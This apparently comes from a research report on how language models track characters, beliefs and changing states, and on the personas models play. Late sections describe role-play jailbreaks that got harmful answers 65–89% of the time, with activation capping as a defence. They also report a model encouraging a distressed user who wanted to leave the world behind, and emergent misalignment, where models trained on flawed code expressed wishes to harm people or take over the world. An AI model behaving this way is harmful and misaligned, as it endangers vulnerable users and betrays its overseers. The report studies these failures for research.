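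### Who can see what

In another version of the story, an added sentence establishes that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his. Bob should now know what is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a *visibility lookback*. In this mechanism, the model creates an ID for the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens use that ID to retrieve information about the person observed.

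The test copied activations from a story in which the person in the question can see the other's actions into a story in which that person can't. A successful copy changes the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Copying only the sentence about visibility worked at layers 10 to 23, and copying only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Copying both worked from layer 10 onwards, including layers 24 to 31, where neither worked alone. The proposed explanation is that in those layers the model matches a pointer in the question to an address in the visibility sentence, so copying only one of them leaves a mismatch.

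Prakash and colleagues speculate that this lookback retrieves the ordering ID of the person observed. In Bob's case, this would give the model access to what Carla did. They can't tell from stories with two characters whether this is right.

### How far the lookback result reaches

These experiments are some of the best evidence that language models can keep two people's beliefs separate by a systematic procedure. The procedure combines two of the explanations that this report compares. The model links Carla, the cup and the coffee as it reads, before any question, and these links serve as an index. It works out what Carla believes only when the question comes, using the index to retrieve the information on demand.

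However, the stories are very simple. They come from four templates, and the researchers analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly. They tested fifteen models and chose the three that scored above 80% both with and without sentences about visibility, so the results don't explain how the weaker models fail. In the printed examples, each person is either right about a container or has no belief about it, whereas David, in the false-belief task, wrongly thinks the wine is still in the garage. A model can therefore answer correctly by tracking who did or saw what, without representing a false belief.

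The stories also have few characters. With three characters, three containers and three drinks, none of the three models consistently handled the sentences about visibility. Prakash and colleagues did find the same binding and answer lookbacks in Qwen 2.5 14B when the stories left those sentences out. But ordering IDs are a positional mechanism, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results suggest that position becomes unreliable in the middle of a longer list. A causal model that agrees almost perfectly with a language model on stories with two characters may therefore still be incomplete for stories with twenty.

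Prakash and colleagues also tested more varied stories from BigToM, an existing theory-of-mind dataset that includes false beliefs. They could repeat only some of their experiments on Llama 3 70B, because few of the stories have suitable counterfactual partners. In one pair, the original answer was "almond milk" and the counterfactual answer was "thrilling plot". Copying the last token's activations from the counterfactual story into the original at layers 33 to 51 made the model answer "oat milk", the other option in the original story. Copying them after layer 59 made it answer "thrilling plot". These layers are close to those for Bob and Carla, and the visibility experiments also gave similar results.

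Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They report that the model seems to follow the same steps in both sets of stories, but that the directions carrying the information differ significantly. In Herrmann and Levinstein's terms, the model may have a uniform procedure without a uniform representation. A direction that researchers find in template stories might therefore have no effect in a novel, even if the model follows the same steps in both.

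Later work suggests that models can also reach a character's belief without a lookback. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) distinguishes a slot that holds a value, such as a location, from the mechanism that selects between a character's belief and reality. It also reports an "asserted" route to the same slot that uses no lookback, apparently when the text directly states what someone believes. The paper takes no position on whether these mechanisms amount to belief.

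In another patching study, *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026), mental states seem to appear much earlier in the model. Li, Shi and Deng ran a model on negotiations and copied its activations into a second copy of the same model, which had to name each speaker's beliefs, desires and intentions. Activations from the first few layers generally gave the best results, although no layer of either model they tested gave more than about 41% accuracy. This doesn't contradict the lookback results, because activations in the first layers are still close to the words of the text, and the second copy may have worked out the mental states itself, much as it would from the dialogue.

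### Components that turn text into a story

All these experiments test how a model finds one fact about one person. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of a model that contribute to storytelling in general. They drew on a theory by the narratologist David Herman and rated texts from 1 to 5 on agency (the prominence of people who act and experience things), the sequence of events, and world-building. A text's *narrativity* is the average of the three ratings.

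The study covered attention heads, individual neurons and sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that breaks each vector in the residual stream into many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers removed (ablated) the components whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity. In Llama, 1,211 features met this threshold, about 0.1% of the total.

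Ablating the features had by far the largest effect on the stories that Gemma and Llama wrote. For Llama's stories, the average rating fell by 1.53 points for agency, 1.20 for events and 1.03 for world. Ablating the same number of random features lowered the ratings by about 0.1 points or less. Removing the selected attention heads made little difference.

The researchers also grouped the features by the rating they correlated with most strongly and ablated each group separately. For example, given a prompt for a story about repairing a bicycle, the unaltered Llama wrote about a cyclist who swerves to avoid a car, hits a pothole and falls. Without the agency features, it wrote that bicycle repair takes patience and starts with identifying the problem. Without the event features, it described a boy called John who has a flat tyre and wants to ride to the park, but the story hardly progressed.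 Without the world features, it wrote a fairly normal story about a flat tyre. The table shows the average change in Llama's ratings over all the story prompts.

| Features removed | Agency | Events | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Events | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| World | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

If the groups matched Herman's three dimensions, removing each one would mainly lower the rating for its own dimension. This happens with the agency and event groups, but removing the agency features damages the sequence of events more than removing the event features does. The groups are nearly equal in size in Llama, so this isn't because there were more agency features. Removing the world features has no special effect on world building. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the match with the theory as partial.

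Some of the features may have little to do with narrative. One Gemma feature with one of the strongest correlations, 0.86, was automatically labeled "punctuation and sentence endings". Ablating hundreds of features at once can also push activations outside their normal range. The random ablations partly control for this, as does a comparison between tasks. Relative to random ablation, removing the narrative features lowered accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short English story by 9.1 percentage points in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama. It did not cause a comparable drop on elementary science questions.

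The large effect of the agency features suggests that people are central to how these models produce stories. But a model could need those features to write about people at all and still keep no stable record of any one person. Turning a story into repair instructions removes the character, so it can't show whether the model would have kept her consistent. A more direct test would weaken the agency features only slightly, so that the model still writes a story about Mary, and check whether she starts to act out of character, for example by ordering steak.

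## Whether a character's state is kept up to date or rebuilt when asked

The lookback experiments traced how a model retrieves facts that stay the same throughout a short story. If Mary gives up her diet in chapter three, the model also has to determine which of two conflicting passages still holds. It could do this when it reads about the change, or only when the story next depends on what she eats. The most detailed evidence on this comes from texts about boxes rather than people.

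### Putting, removing and moving

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues used a version of the box task with seven boxes and three operations. *Put* adds a new object to a box, *remove* takes one out, and *move* transfers one between boxes. For example, a peach starts in Box 1 and an apple in Box 0. A watch is then put into Box 1, the apple is moved there too, and the text ends with "Box 1 contains the". The model should then name the peach, the watch and the apple.

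The researchers trained three sets of linear probes on the activations at that last "the". The *global* probes predicted which box each object was in, if any. The *local* probes predicted only whether an object was in the box that the question was about, and the *mention* probes predicted whether the text had mentioned the object. A model that kept a record of every box as it read might have all of this information at the last token, whichever box the question named.

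In CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model, the global probes were right about fewer than 30% of the objects, compared with about 12% by guessing. The local probes were right about nearly 90%, compared with 50% by guessing, and the mention probes also did well. So the probes could recover from the activations which objects had been mentioned and roughly which ones belonged in Box 1, but not where the others were. The local probes' 90% overstates how well they located objects, because most objects aren't in the box in question. When a local probe placed an object in the box, it was right only 57% of the time.

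The models could also store a record of the boxes' contents earlier in the text, so Tang and colleagues probed the box numbers in each operation for the contents of that box so far. When these probes predicted that an object was in a box, they were right only 13% of the time in CodeLlama and 15% in Llama 3.1 70B.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant objects in parallel once the question shows which box matters, rather than replaying the operations in order, one layer after another. In the example, Box 1 holds the peach, then the peach and the watch, then all three objects. If the model replayed these steps, probes for the earlier contents should work best at earlier layers. Instead, they worked best at about the same layers as probes for the final contents, though not as well as those probes.

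One reason for caution is that the models often failed the task in the form the researchers probed. When a single operation had affected the box, Llama 3.1 70B listed its exact contents only 28.8% of the time. With two worked examples in the prompt, it did so 91.3% of the time. The layer test used only correct answers, but a model might use a better method when the prompt makes the task clear. Some of the researchers' other measurements changed when they added worked examples.

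Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion with models that mostly solve their task. In one example, Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the text swaps the contents of R and S. If a model updated all the boxes at once, copying the activations at the full stop after the swap into another run should change its answers about every box. Copying them had only a limited effect, on the box the original question asked about. Copying the activations just before the answer had a stronger effect on questions about all three boxes. The second result is less informative, because even a model that keeps its state up to date has to move that state to the last token before it can answer.

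Oh and Demberg also tested how a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model finds the answer when a question comes. They replaced the attention patterns of a few heads with those from a text that had different objects and the first two boxes in reverse order. "Rabbit" became much more likely as the answer, although the right answer was still "sock". The object in the same position in the other text, an egg, hardly became more likely. These heads therefore carry information about where to look, not what is there. Oh and Demberg infer that the model leaves the original pairs unchanged, keeps some information about the swap, and uses it to redirect the search when a question comes. That would be like reading chapter one with a note that Mary's diet has changed, instead of reading a corrected description of Mary. Their main experiments involve only one swap, though, so they can't show how the model handles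 many swaps.

### How removal works

For *put*, Tang and colleagues found a mechanism much like the one that retrieves a box's original contents. The two mechanisms use mostly different attention heads to link an object to its box, but swapping those heads reduced accuracy only slightly. Both pass on an object's position through largely the same directions in the activations.

*Remove* works differently. The researchers compared how likely each object was to be the next word with and without a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". Adding the sentence lowered the removed object's rank among the objects. It also lowered it, though by less, when the question was about a different box, where the removal should have made no difference.

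They then trained probes to tell whether an object had never been in a box, was in it, or had been removed from it. In the removal sentence, the probes could read this at both the object's name and the box's number, and more accurately at the number. But erasing the information at the number changed nothing, while erasing it at the name made the model list the removed object again. CodeLlama therefore seems to put a *suppression tag* on the object itself, which marks the jar as removed but doesn't specify from which box. The model doesn't use the more useful information, also present in its activations, that the jar has left Box 2.

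This shortcut never causes a mistake in the original test, because each object exists only once. Suppose instead that Box 0 contains a pill, and Box 3 contains a jar and another pill. The model reads an instruction to remove the pill from Box 0, then a question about what Box 3 contains. It finds the jar and the pill that belong to Box 3, but the tag from the removal sentence makes "pill" less likely. It therefore answers only "jar", even though the second pill is still in Box 3.

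Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which they expected the tag to cause errors. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object, and how often erasing the tag restored the object in those cases.

| Situation | Left out, CodeLlama 13B | Left out, Llama 3.1 70B | Brought back, CodeLlama 13B | Brought back, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
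| Two boxes hold a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach and later puts it in another box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The errors appeared where the researchers had predicted them, except that Llama almost never failed when an object came back. Its 50% in the last column is therefore based on about three texts. Erasing the tag helped CodeLlama least when an object came back, probably because the model also has to work out which operation came last. The repair rates are for the best layer in each case, so they are somewhat higher than they would be with a layer chosen in advance.

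Suppose Mary and Joan each have a train ticket, and Mary loses hers. A model that uses the same shortcut for people might write that the inspector throws Joan off the train. Tang and colleagues didn't test stories like this, but a similar confusion appeared in the false-belief stories, where David's ignorance affected a model's answers about Marta.

### Models that learn to compute a state

Transformers can learn a more systematic method. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small models on *permutations*, which are rearrangements of a fixed set of objects. The task is like reading a list of instructions that each rearrange some or all of five coats on five hooks, and giving the order of the coats after every instruction. Each training sequence had 100 rearrangements.

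The models learned one of two methods. In the *associative* method, each layer combines neighbouring groups of rearrangements, so the groups double in length from layer to layer. If *h*(*t*, *l*) is the combined effect stored at token *t* and layer *l*, then

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l−1) · h(t, l−1)

where the dot means carrying out the first group and then the second. With four rearrangements a, b, c and d, the first layer stores "a then b" at the second token and "c then d" at the fourth. The second layer combines them into the effect of all four. Eight rearrangements take three layers, and 100 take seven.

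In the other method, the model first works out whether the whole sequence amounts to an odd or an even number of swaps, which rules out half the possible orders. It then finds the right order among the rest by combining groups. Models that used this method generally did worse on longer sequences. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. With either method, accuracy fell steeply once sequences got much longer than those in training.

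Patching supported this account. At deeper layers, the model no longer depended on activations from the early part of the sequence, and that part grew exponentially longer with depth. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence that any model went through the rearrangements one at a time. So even these models don't keep a record and revise it, as a person with a list of hooks would. But they do work out the whole arrangement at every token, including the locations of coats nobody has asked about. CodeLlama didn't seem to do this with its boxes.

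Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference arises mainly because their texts name the objects. "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" names the apple, so the model can find it later without knowing what was in Box 0 at the time. Training may matter at least as much. The permutation models had to give the full arrangement after every step, while CodeLlama learned to predict the next word in ordinary text and code, which rarely requires listing where everything is.

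Fiction contains both kinds of sentence. "Mary gave Tom her umbrella" names the object, while "Tom took whatever Mary was carrying" leaves it unnamed, so a model must work out what Mary had before it can work out what Tom has. If Tang and colleagues are right, researchers looking for a maintained state should use sentences of the second kind.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer needs the results of the one before, so the model can carry out only that many steps in a row before it produces the next token, however long the text is. It can do many computations in parallel within each step, but some problems can't be parallelized indefinitely.

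William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and others have worked out what this implies, and Li, Guo and Andreas summarise the results for permutations. With three coats, a fixed number of layers can be enough for a list of any length, because the order of the coats depends only on two simple counts. With five coats, the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the list's length. The three-coat problem belongs to a class called TC⁰, which circuits of constant depth can solve. The five-coat problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, which most computer scientists believe is larger than TC⁰, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, any given transformer will fail at the five-coat problem once the list is long enough, however it was trained.

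But logarithms grow slowly, so if each doubling took one layer, twenty layers could combine about a million rearrangements, more than any novel contains. The formal limit therefore can't explain why CodeLlama goes wrong after a single removal. Most facts about characters are also easier to update than the coats. If the text says that Mary has moved to Leeds, her earlier moves don't matter, and the model only has to find the latest statement of where she lives.

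Writing out intermediate steps loosens the limit, because each new token gives the model another pass through all its layers, and that pass can use the results already written. If a model writes "Mary now eats meat" after chapter three, it can start from that sentence later. Tang and colleagues suggest that written steps would also help by dividing a long list of operations into short stretches. In their probes, the information at the box numbers became harder to read as the list grew.

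The model also has to write down the right things. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, gave models logs of services gaining and losing permission to use resources. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 lines correctly when it saw them one at a time. When it had to keep its own summary and rewrite it every 16 events, it did no better than guessing after 256 events. The summaries had room to spare, but only 8 of 80 still mentioned the permission in question. The model had dropped entries it considered inactive and never restored them. A novelist's notes would fail in the same way if the novelist removed Mary's diet because nobody had eaten for three chapters.

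Models trained to reason at length don't reliably avoid such problems either. When Yen and colleagues tested them on very long texts, they often did worse than the base models they were built from. Many ran out of space for their answer before getting far, and some made assumptions that oversimplified the problem.

### When an old fact persists

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a fact changes but the old version stays in the text, in *When Context Changes*. In one example, someone's preferred diet changes from gluten-free to Mediterranean, and the model still answers "gluten-free". They call this *stale binding*, meaning that the model has linked the diet to the right variable but returned an outdated value.

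In a simple version of the test, the text repeatedly assigned a new value to the same variable. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made 333 errors, and 331 of them were old values of the right variable. It was nearly perfect on texts of the same length without the repeated changes. Newer models stay accurate through more changes. With 256 old values in the text, GPT-4o gave an outdated answer to 32 of 36 questions even with brief written reasoning, while GPT-5 made no mistakes.

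Recent models fail to track the current state when each change depends on earlier ones. In logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of its responses ran out of space. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt gave them the current state, which suggests they could use that information but couldn't reliably work it out from the log.

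The researchers also looked inside two smaller models and found that the new value was usually present when the model gave an old one. Just before a wrong answer, a probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama, compared with 3.2% to 6.4% with shuffled labels. This shows that the model can have the right fact available and still give the old one. It doesn't show that the model had maintained the new value since the change, because attention could have brought both values to the last token when the question came.

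Guo and colleagues explain the errors as a competition for attention. In their simplified model, the chance of choosing the current value depends on its attention score *s*_c and on the scores *s*_j of all *k* old values:

P(current) ÷ P(any old value) = exp(s_c / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(s_j / T)

*T* sets how strongly differences in score affect the choice. Suppose *T* is 1 and the current value scores 2 points more than each old one. The model then chooses correctly 88% of the time when there is one old value, but only 42% of the time when there are ten, although the current value still has the highest score.

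An intervention supports this explanation. When the researchers increased attention to the current value and reduced it to the old ones, by an amount they adjusted for each text, accuracy rose by 45 to 79 percentage points in five models. However, a program first had to identify the current value, so the method is more useful for locating the error than for fixing it. A fixed adjustment barely helped a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, while a plain reminder of the current value raised its accuracy from 41% to 99%.

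Some of their dialogues mentioned the old preference again and made clear that it was out of date. Moving that mention closer to the question raised the share of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7% in Qwen, while GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either case. This result matters particularly for fiction, because novels often contain such mentions. If an old friend reminisces in chapter nine about Mary's vegetarian days, a weaker model might have her refuse steak in chapter ten. The qualified cheeseburger stories showed that people have a milder version of this difficulty.

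Repeated changes may not be the main problem in general. In Guo and Guo's logs, two Qwen models performed almost the same whether the permission in question changed 3 times or 17. Adding events about other permissions, or making the log longer, did more harm. This task differs from tracking a variable, which can have many old values, because a permission can only hold or not hold. Tracking a character in a novel involves both difficulties, because her circumstances change and hundreds of pages are about other people.

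### Whether a rebuilt state is still a model

There is a good case that a language model has a model of Mary even if it rebuilds her state from the text for every question, provided it always gets her state right. No set of questions could distinguish it from one that kept her state up to date, so a Dennettian would have no objection. Harding's conditions would also allow it, because they don't require the state to have existed since chapter three. The Othello network meets those conditions, although it rebuilds its representation of the board at every token.

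An experiment with event logs gives this position some practical support. Guo and Guo built a program that updated a table of permissions after every event, and compared it with one that kept the whole log and selected the relevant lines after it received the question. With 256 events, the two methods led to equally good answers in one of the two settings they studied.

One argument against rebuilding a character's state only when asked is that a story may not prompt the model to retrieve the facts it needs. A question about Mary's diet identifies the fact to retrieve, but a sentence in which Tom books a table at a steakhouse for her birthday doesn't mention what she eats. A transformer searches the earlier text at every token, even without a question. But it has to identify her diet as relevant before retrieving it, and models have trouble finding distant facts that share no words with the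 current passage. A record of Mary that became available whenever she appeared would make this easier.

Separate reconstructions can also contradict one another. In the story of the two pills, the same model could say correctly that Box 0 no longer holds a pill and wrongly that Box 3 doesn't either. A maintained record can also be wrong, but every answer that draws on it should be wrong in the same way. Searching the text also gets harder as it grows. One of the strongest models that Guo and Guo tested, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.95 when it read a log of 256 events but 0.87 with 1,024. It scored 0.99 when it received the current state instead of the longer log.

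These objections seem stronger against existing models than against the idea of rebuilding a character's state. If a model always rebuilt Mary's state correctly, even when nobody asked about her, it would be hard to say what it lacked. Whether the model uses the same state for different purposes matters more than when it builds that state. If researchers altered the passage in chapter three, every later scene that depends on Mary's diet should change too. CodeLlama falls well short of this with its boxes, because it gathers only what one question requires and relies on a tag that doesn't depend on which box the object came from.

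## The character the model itself plays

In the experiments described so far, a text stated or implied the facts about a character, and the model had to find, combine or update them. A model that speaks as a character also has to supply facts that no text contains. If a user asks a model to play Mary and then asks where she went to school, the model will name a school. The model may have chosen that school before the question or made it up in response.

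A persona that is sarcastic in every reply has a stable manner. It also has settled facts if a question about its past, such as where it went to school, already has an answer before anyone asks, and everything it says later agrees with that answer. An improvising actor can be sarcastic all evening without deciding anything about the character's past, so a stable manner isn't evidence of settled facts.

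### Twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a role. The conversation opens with hidden text that describes an assistant, and the model continues it with what such an assistant would probably say. The model's training text includes novels, screenplays and interviews, so it can draw on many kinds of character. A user can therefore push it towards a role its developers never intended.

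Shanahan and colleagues describe a language model as playing a *superposition* of characters rather than a single one chosen in advance. The superposition is the range of characters that fit the conversation so far, some more probable than others. Each new exchange rules some out.

They compare it with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. They argue that a model playing the first part doesn't pick an object and only gives answers that agree with its earlier ones. The user can show this by giving up, asking what the object was, and then regenerating the reply. The model might name a teapot the first time and a violin the second, both consistent with all its answers. If it had picked the teapot at the start, the violin shouldn't appear.

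If the object changes, the model hadn't chosen one. The model may not have chosen one even if the object stays the same, because "violin" may be the most likely answer when the user asks. Shanahan and colleagues also report no counts and take no position on whether a model represents characters internally. In a footnote, they mention an easy remedy, letting the model write down an object in a monologue that the user can't see.

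Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, explains why the object a model says it secretly chose can change. The model's weights are fixed, so its activations depend only on the tokens so far. Suppose a user tells a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". The activations after "DONE" are the same in every game. The only randomness comes from the program that picks each next token using the model's probabilities. If the model later says 3 in one game and 7 in another, it can't have chosen different numbers before the user asked for the number.

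### Guessing games

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, and then asked whether it was one particular number. They ran 200 separate trials for each number. A player who has chosen a number and answers honestly must satisfy

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

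Eleven of the models scored below 0.05, because they answered no to nearly every number. A few came close to 1, including Llama 3.1 8B with 0.98 and one version of GPT-4o with 1.085. But a model that answered yes to every number 10% of the time would also score 1 without having chosen a number. The same GPT-4o version scored 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty, so its score near 1 with ten looks like a coincidence.

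When set to nearly always pick the most likely token, this GPT-4o version answered yes to 7 about 90% of the time and rarely to any other number. The measurement can't distinguish between a model that is always thinking of 7 and one that simply prefers 7 when the question comes.

In a longer game, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had to think of an object and say, for example, whether it was heavier than a cat. Huang and colleagues stopped the game when no object on their list fitted all the answers, or after 250 questions. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games and GPT-4o in 173, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the lack of a hidden object. But GPT-4o contradicted itself in 145 games even when the prompt named the object at every step and listed the correct rankings by weight, length and so on, so most of the contradictions seem to come from something else, such as mistakes in the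 comparisons. A model could also avoid contradictions without ever choosing a word. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) includes a version of twenty questions in which a model loses if it contradicts itself, and such a model could win by checking each answer against its earlier ones.

Huang and colleagues' third test resembles a card trick. The model is told to think of four numbers, then to copy, move and discard them. Whatever the numbers, the last one left should equal one that it set aside earlier. Llama 3.1 405B managed this in 26% of trials, and most other models in under 6%. Models that write out their reasoning did much better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 145, though o4-mini did so in only 54. R1's success doesn't show that it chose its numbers at the start, because it could have picked them after the final question and then worked through the whole trick in writing.

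A model that fails these games may still be able to keep a secret once it has one. Shkolnikov tested this with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the prompt only told the models to choose one of ten options secretly, their later answers were spread across all ten. When it said "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the models gave about 99.9% of their probability to that option, and their answers no longer changed when the question was repeated. Shkolnikov also let a model pick an option at random and added the choice to the conversation. The model's later answers matched that choice about 99% of the time.

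*Hidden Commitment* (2026) found a similar pattern in activations when a Qwen model chose between sources rather than characters. Each prompt contained two documents that supported different answers. While the model was forming its answer, a direction in its activations separated the cases almost perfectly by the document it would follow. Probes at the end of the prompt were much less accurate, so this choice, too, became clear only when the model had to use it.

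### The effect of private notes

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested the remedy from Shanahan and colleagues' footnote. Models either hosted a game of Hangman or played a patient whose illness a medical student had to work out. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into several copies. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word or illness that fitted the conversation so far. The model passed if it had kept the secret to itself and then confirmed only the candidate that matched the secret it revealed.

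The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed. With private notes, the model rewrote a short hidden text at every turn. In the last column, its input included all its earlier reasoning, which chat programs normally discard between turns.

| Task and model | Conversation only | Private notes | All earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 76 | 94 |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 98 | 82 |
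| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4 | 92 | 94 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12 | 100 | 98 |
| Patient, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 70 | 66 |
| Patient, GPT-OSS 120B | 26 | 96 | 54 |
| Patient, Qwen3 32B | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| Patient, Qwen3 235B | 14 | 56 | 82 |

Without notes, the models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several different words in Hangman, but when playing a patient it tended to deny every illness, including the one it had named. Qwen3 32B often revealed the illness during the conversation, which may also be why notes helped it so little. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve material from a conversation, never got a model above 14% in Hangman, because the secret word had never been in the conversation.

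Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model can't play such games properly from the public conversation alone. Suppose the letters so far fit both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses J. The right reply is yes if the secret word is "jazz" and no if it is "fuzz". But the model's input is the same text in both cases, so it has only one set of probabilities for its reply. This rules out different secrets in games with identical text, but not a model that picks "jazz" in every game, which could keep its secret without any notes.

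The default assistant has the same name and developer in every conversation, so training can fix these facts in the weights. Facts that should vary are more difficult, such as the illness of a newly invented patient or the murderer in a new detective story. The detective story is the easier of these two cases because its text differs between runs, and the activations could favour one suspect long before the story names anyone. Researchers could test this by generating the last chapter many times from the same point and counting how often the murderer is the same.

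In these experiments, private notes settle a fact by recording it in text the model can look up. The experiments are good evidence that a model can retrieve a fact on demand, and they show that it can act consistently on a fact about the character it plays. They don't show that it maintains such facts without writing them down.

### Directions for traits

Manner is easier to find in activations. In 2025, Chen and others introduced *persona vectors*, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, describes as directions in the residual stream that correspond to personality traits. From a description of a trait in ordinary words, the method generates responses with and without the trait, then subtracts their average activations:

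v = mean(h | trait) − mean(h | no trait)

Steering replaces the activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Researchers can also monitor the trait without steering, by measuring how far the activations point along *v*.

Chen and others found directions in a model's activations for evil, for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and for a tendency to make things up. Instructions, examples in the prompt and further training could all shift the activations along these directions. In Harding's terms, the activations carry information about the trait and the model uses it. Geng and colleagues compared such directions with human ratings and found that they relate to one another much as people think traits do. But two villains with different histories and aims could have nearly the same position along the direction for evil,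 so a persona vector measures a character's manner without determining the facts about that character.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to whole roles. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. Each role had five instructions and 240 questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work. Another language model judged whether the responses were in character. The researchers then averaged the activations over all tokens in the suitable responses to get vectors for each role.

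Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among these vectors. The most important direction was very similar in all three models. Roles such as evaluator and consultant lay towards one end, and bards and ghosts towards the other. The default assistant was almost at the professional end, but had intermediate positions on the other main directions. The *Assistant Axis* is a closely related direction that is simpler to calculate:

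v = mean(h | default assistant) − mean(h | other roles)

Steering along this axis changed who the model claimed to be. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model. After they steered it away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Under stronger steering, it called itself C-17 and said it prayed to the god of the code. The axis also seems to exist before assistant training. When the researchers took versions of the models without that training and steered them towards the assistant end, the models more often described their jobs as supportive ones, such as therapist or consultant.

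Alex Carter has a name and a career, but Lu and colleagues didn't test whether the character would give the same name and history in a later reply. They scored only what kind of persona was speaking. Averaging over many answers also removes most details specific to one character's past. The axis therefore measures the speaker's manner and one important fact, whether the speaker is an AI.

Some instructions try to get harmful answers by telling the model to play someone who would give them. They worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value τ for the position along the axis:

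h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the activations along the axis. The formula raises it to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, this *activation capping* reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of general ability. The models' responses evidently depend on where their activations lie along this axis.

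### Drift in long conversations

Lu and colleagues tested whether the assistant persona lasts by having other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In one case, a distressed user who had grown attached to Llama said they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama encouraged them.

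The user's latest message explains much of this movement, which looks like a persona wearing off over time. The message's content accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on that message than on where the model was before. In another conversation, they told Qwen to play a broker who sells inside information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it had moved back to the assistant's usual range and refused a question about fake passports half the time, even though the instruction to play the broker was still in the text.

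This looks more like a manner the model computes afresh for each reply than a state it maintains. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a user's latest message also reflects the whole conversation, and no real users took part. All three models are also older and smaller than current frontier models, and none wrote out its reasoning. Nor does the result show that Qwen had stopped representing the broker, because a character can answer a dull question in a neutral voice and still be the same character.

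### When narrow training changes the character

Training can change a persona much more lastingly than a conversation can. In 2025, Betley and others trained models to respond to simple programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world, though the training examples mentioned neither. Researchers call this spread of harmful behavior beyond a narrow task *emergent misalignment*.

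*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reviews this result and several related ones. In one, a model trained to use archaic names for birds then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. In another, a model trained on the same flawed code, but with requests that explicitly asked for flaws, didn't become broadly misaligned.

OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into separate features. They found several "misaligned persona" features that became more active after such training. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect, and steering with it could strengthen or suppress the bad behaviour. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the training seems to have strengthened something the model had already learned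 from stories and other writing.

These experiments mostly measure manner and values. Marks and colleagues describe one that comes closer to testing what a model knows about a character. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. The model acted on a fact about the character it was playing, and that fact came from its weights rather than the prompt.

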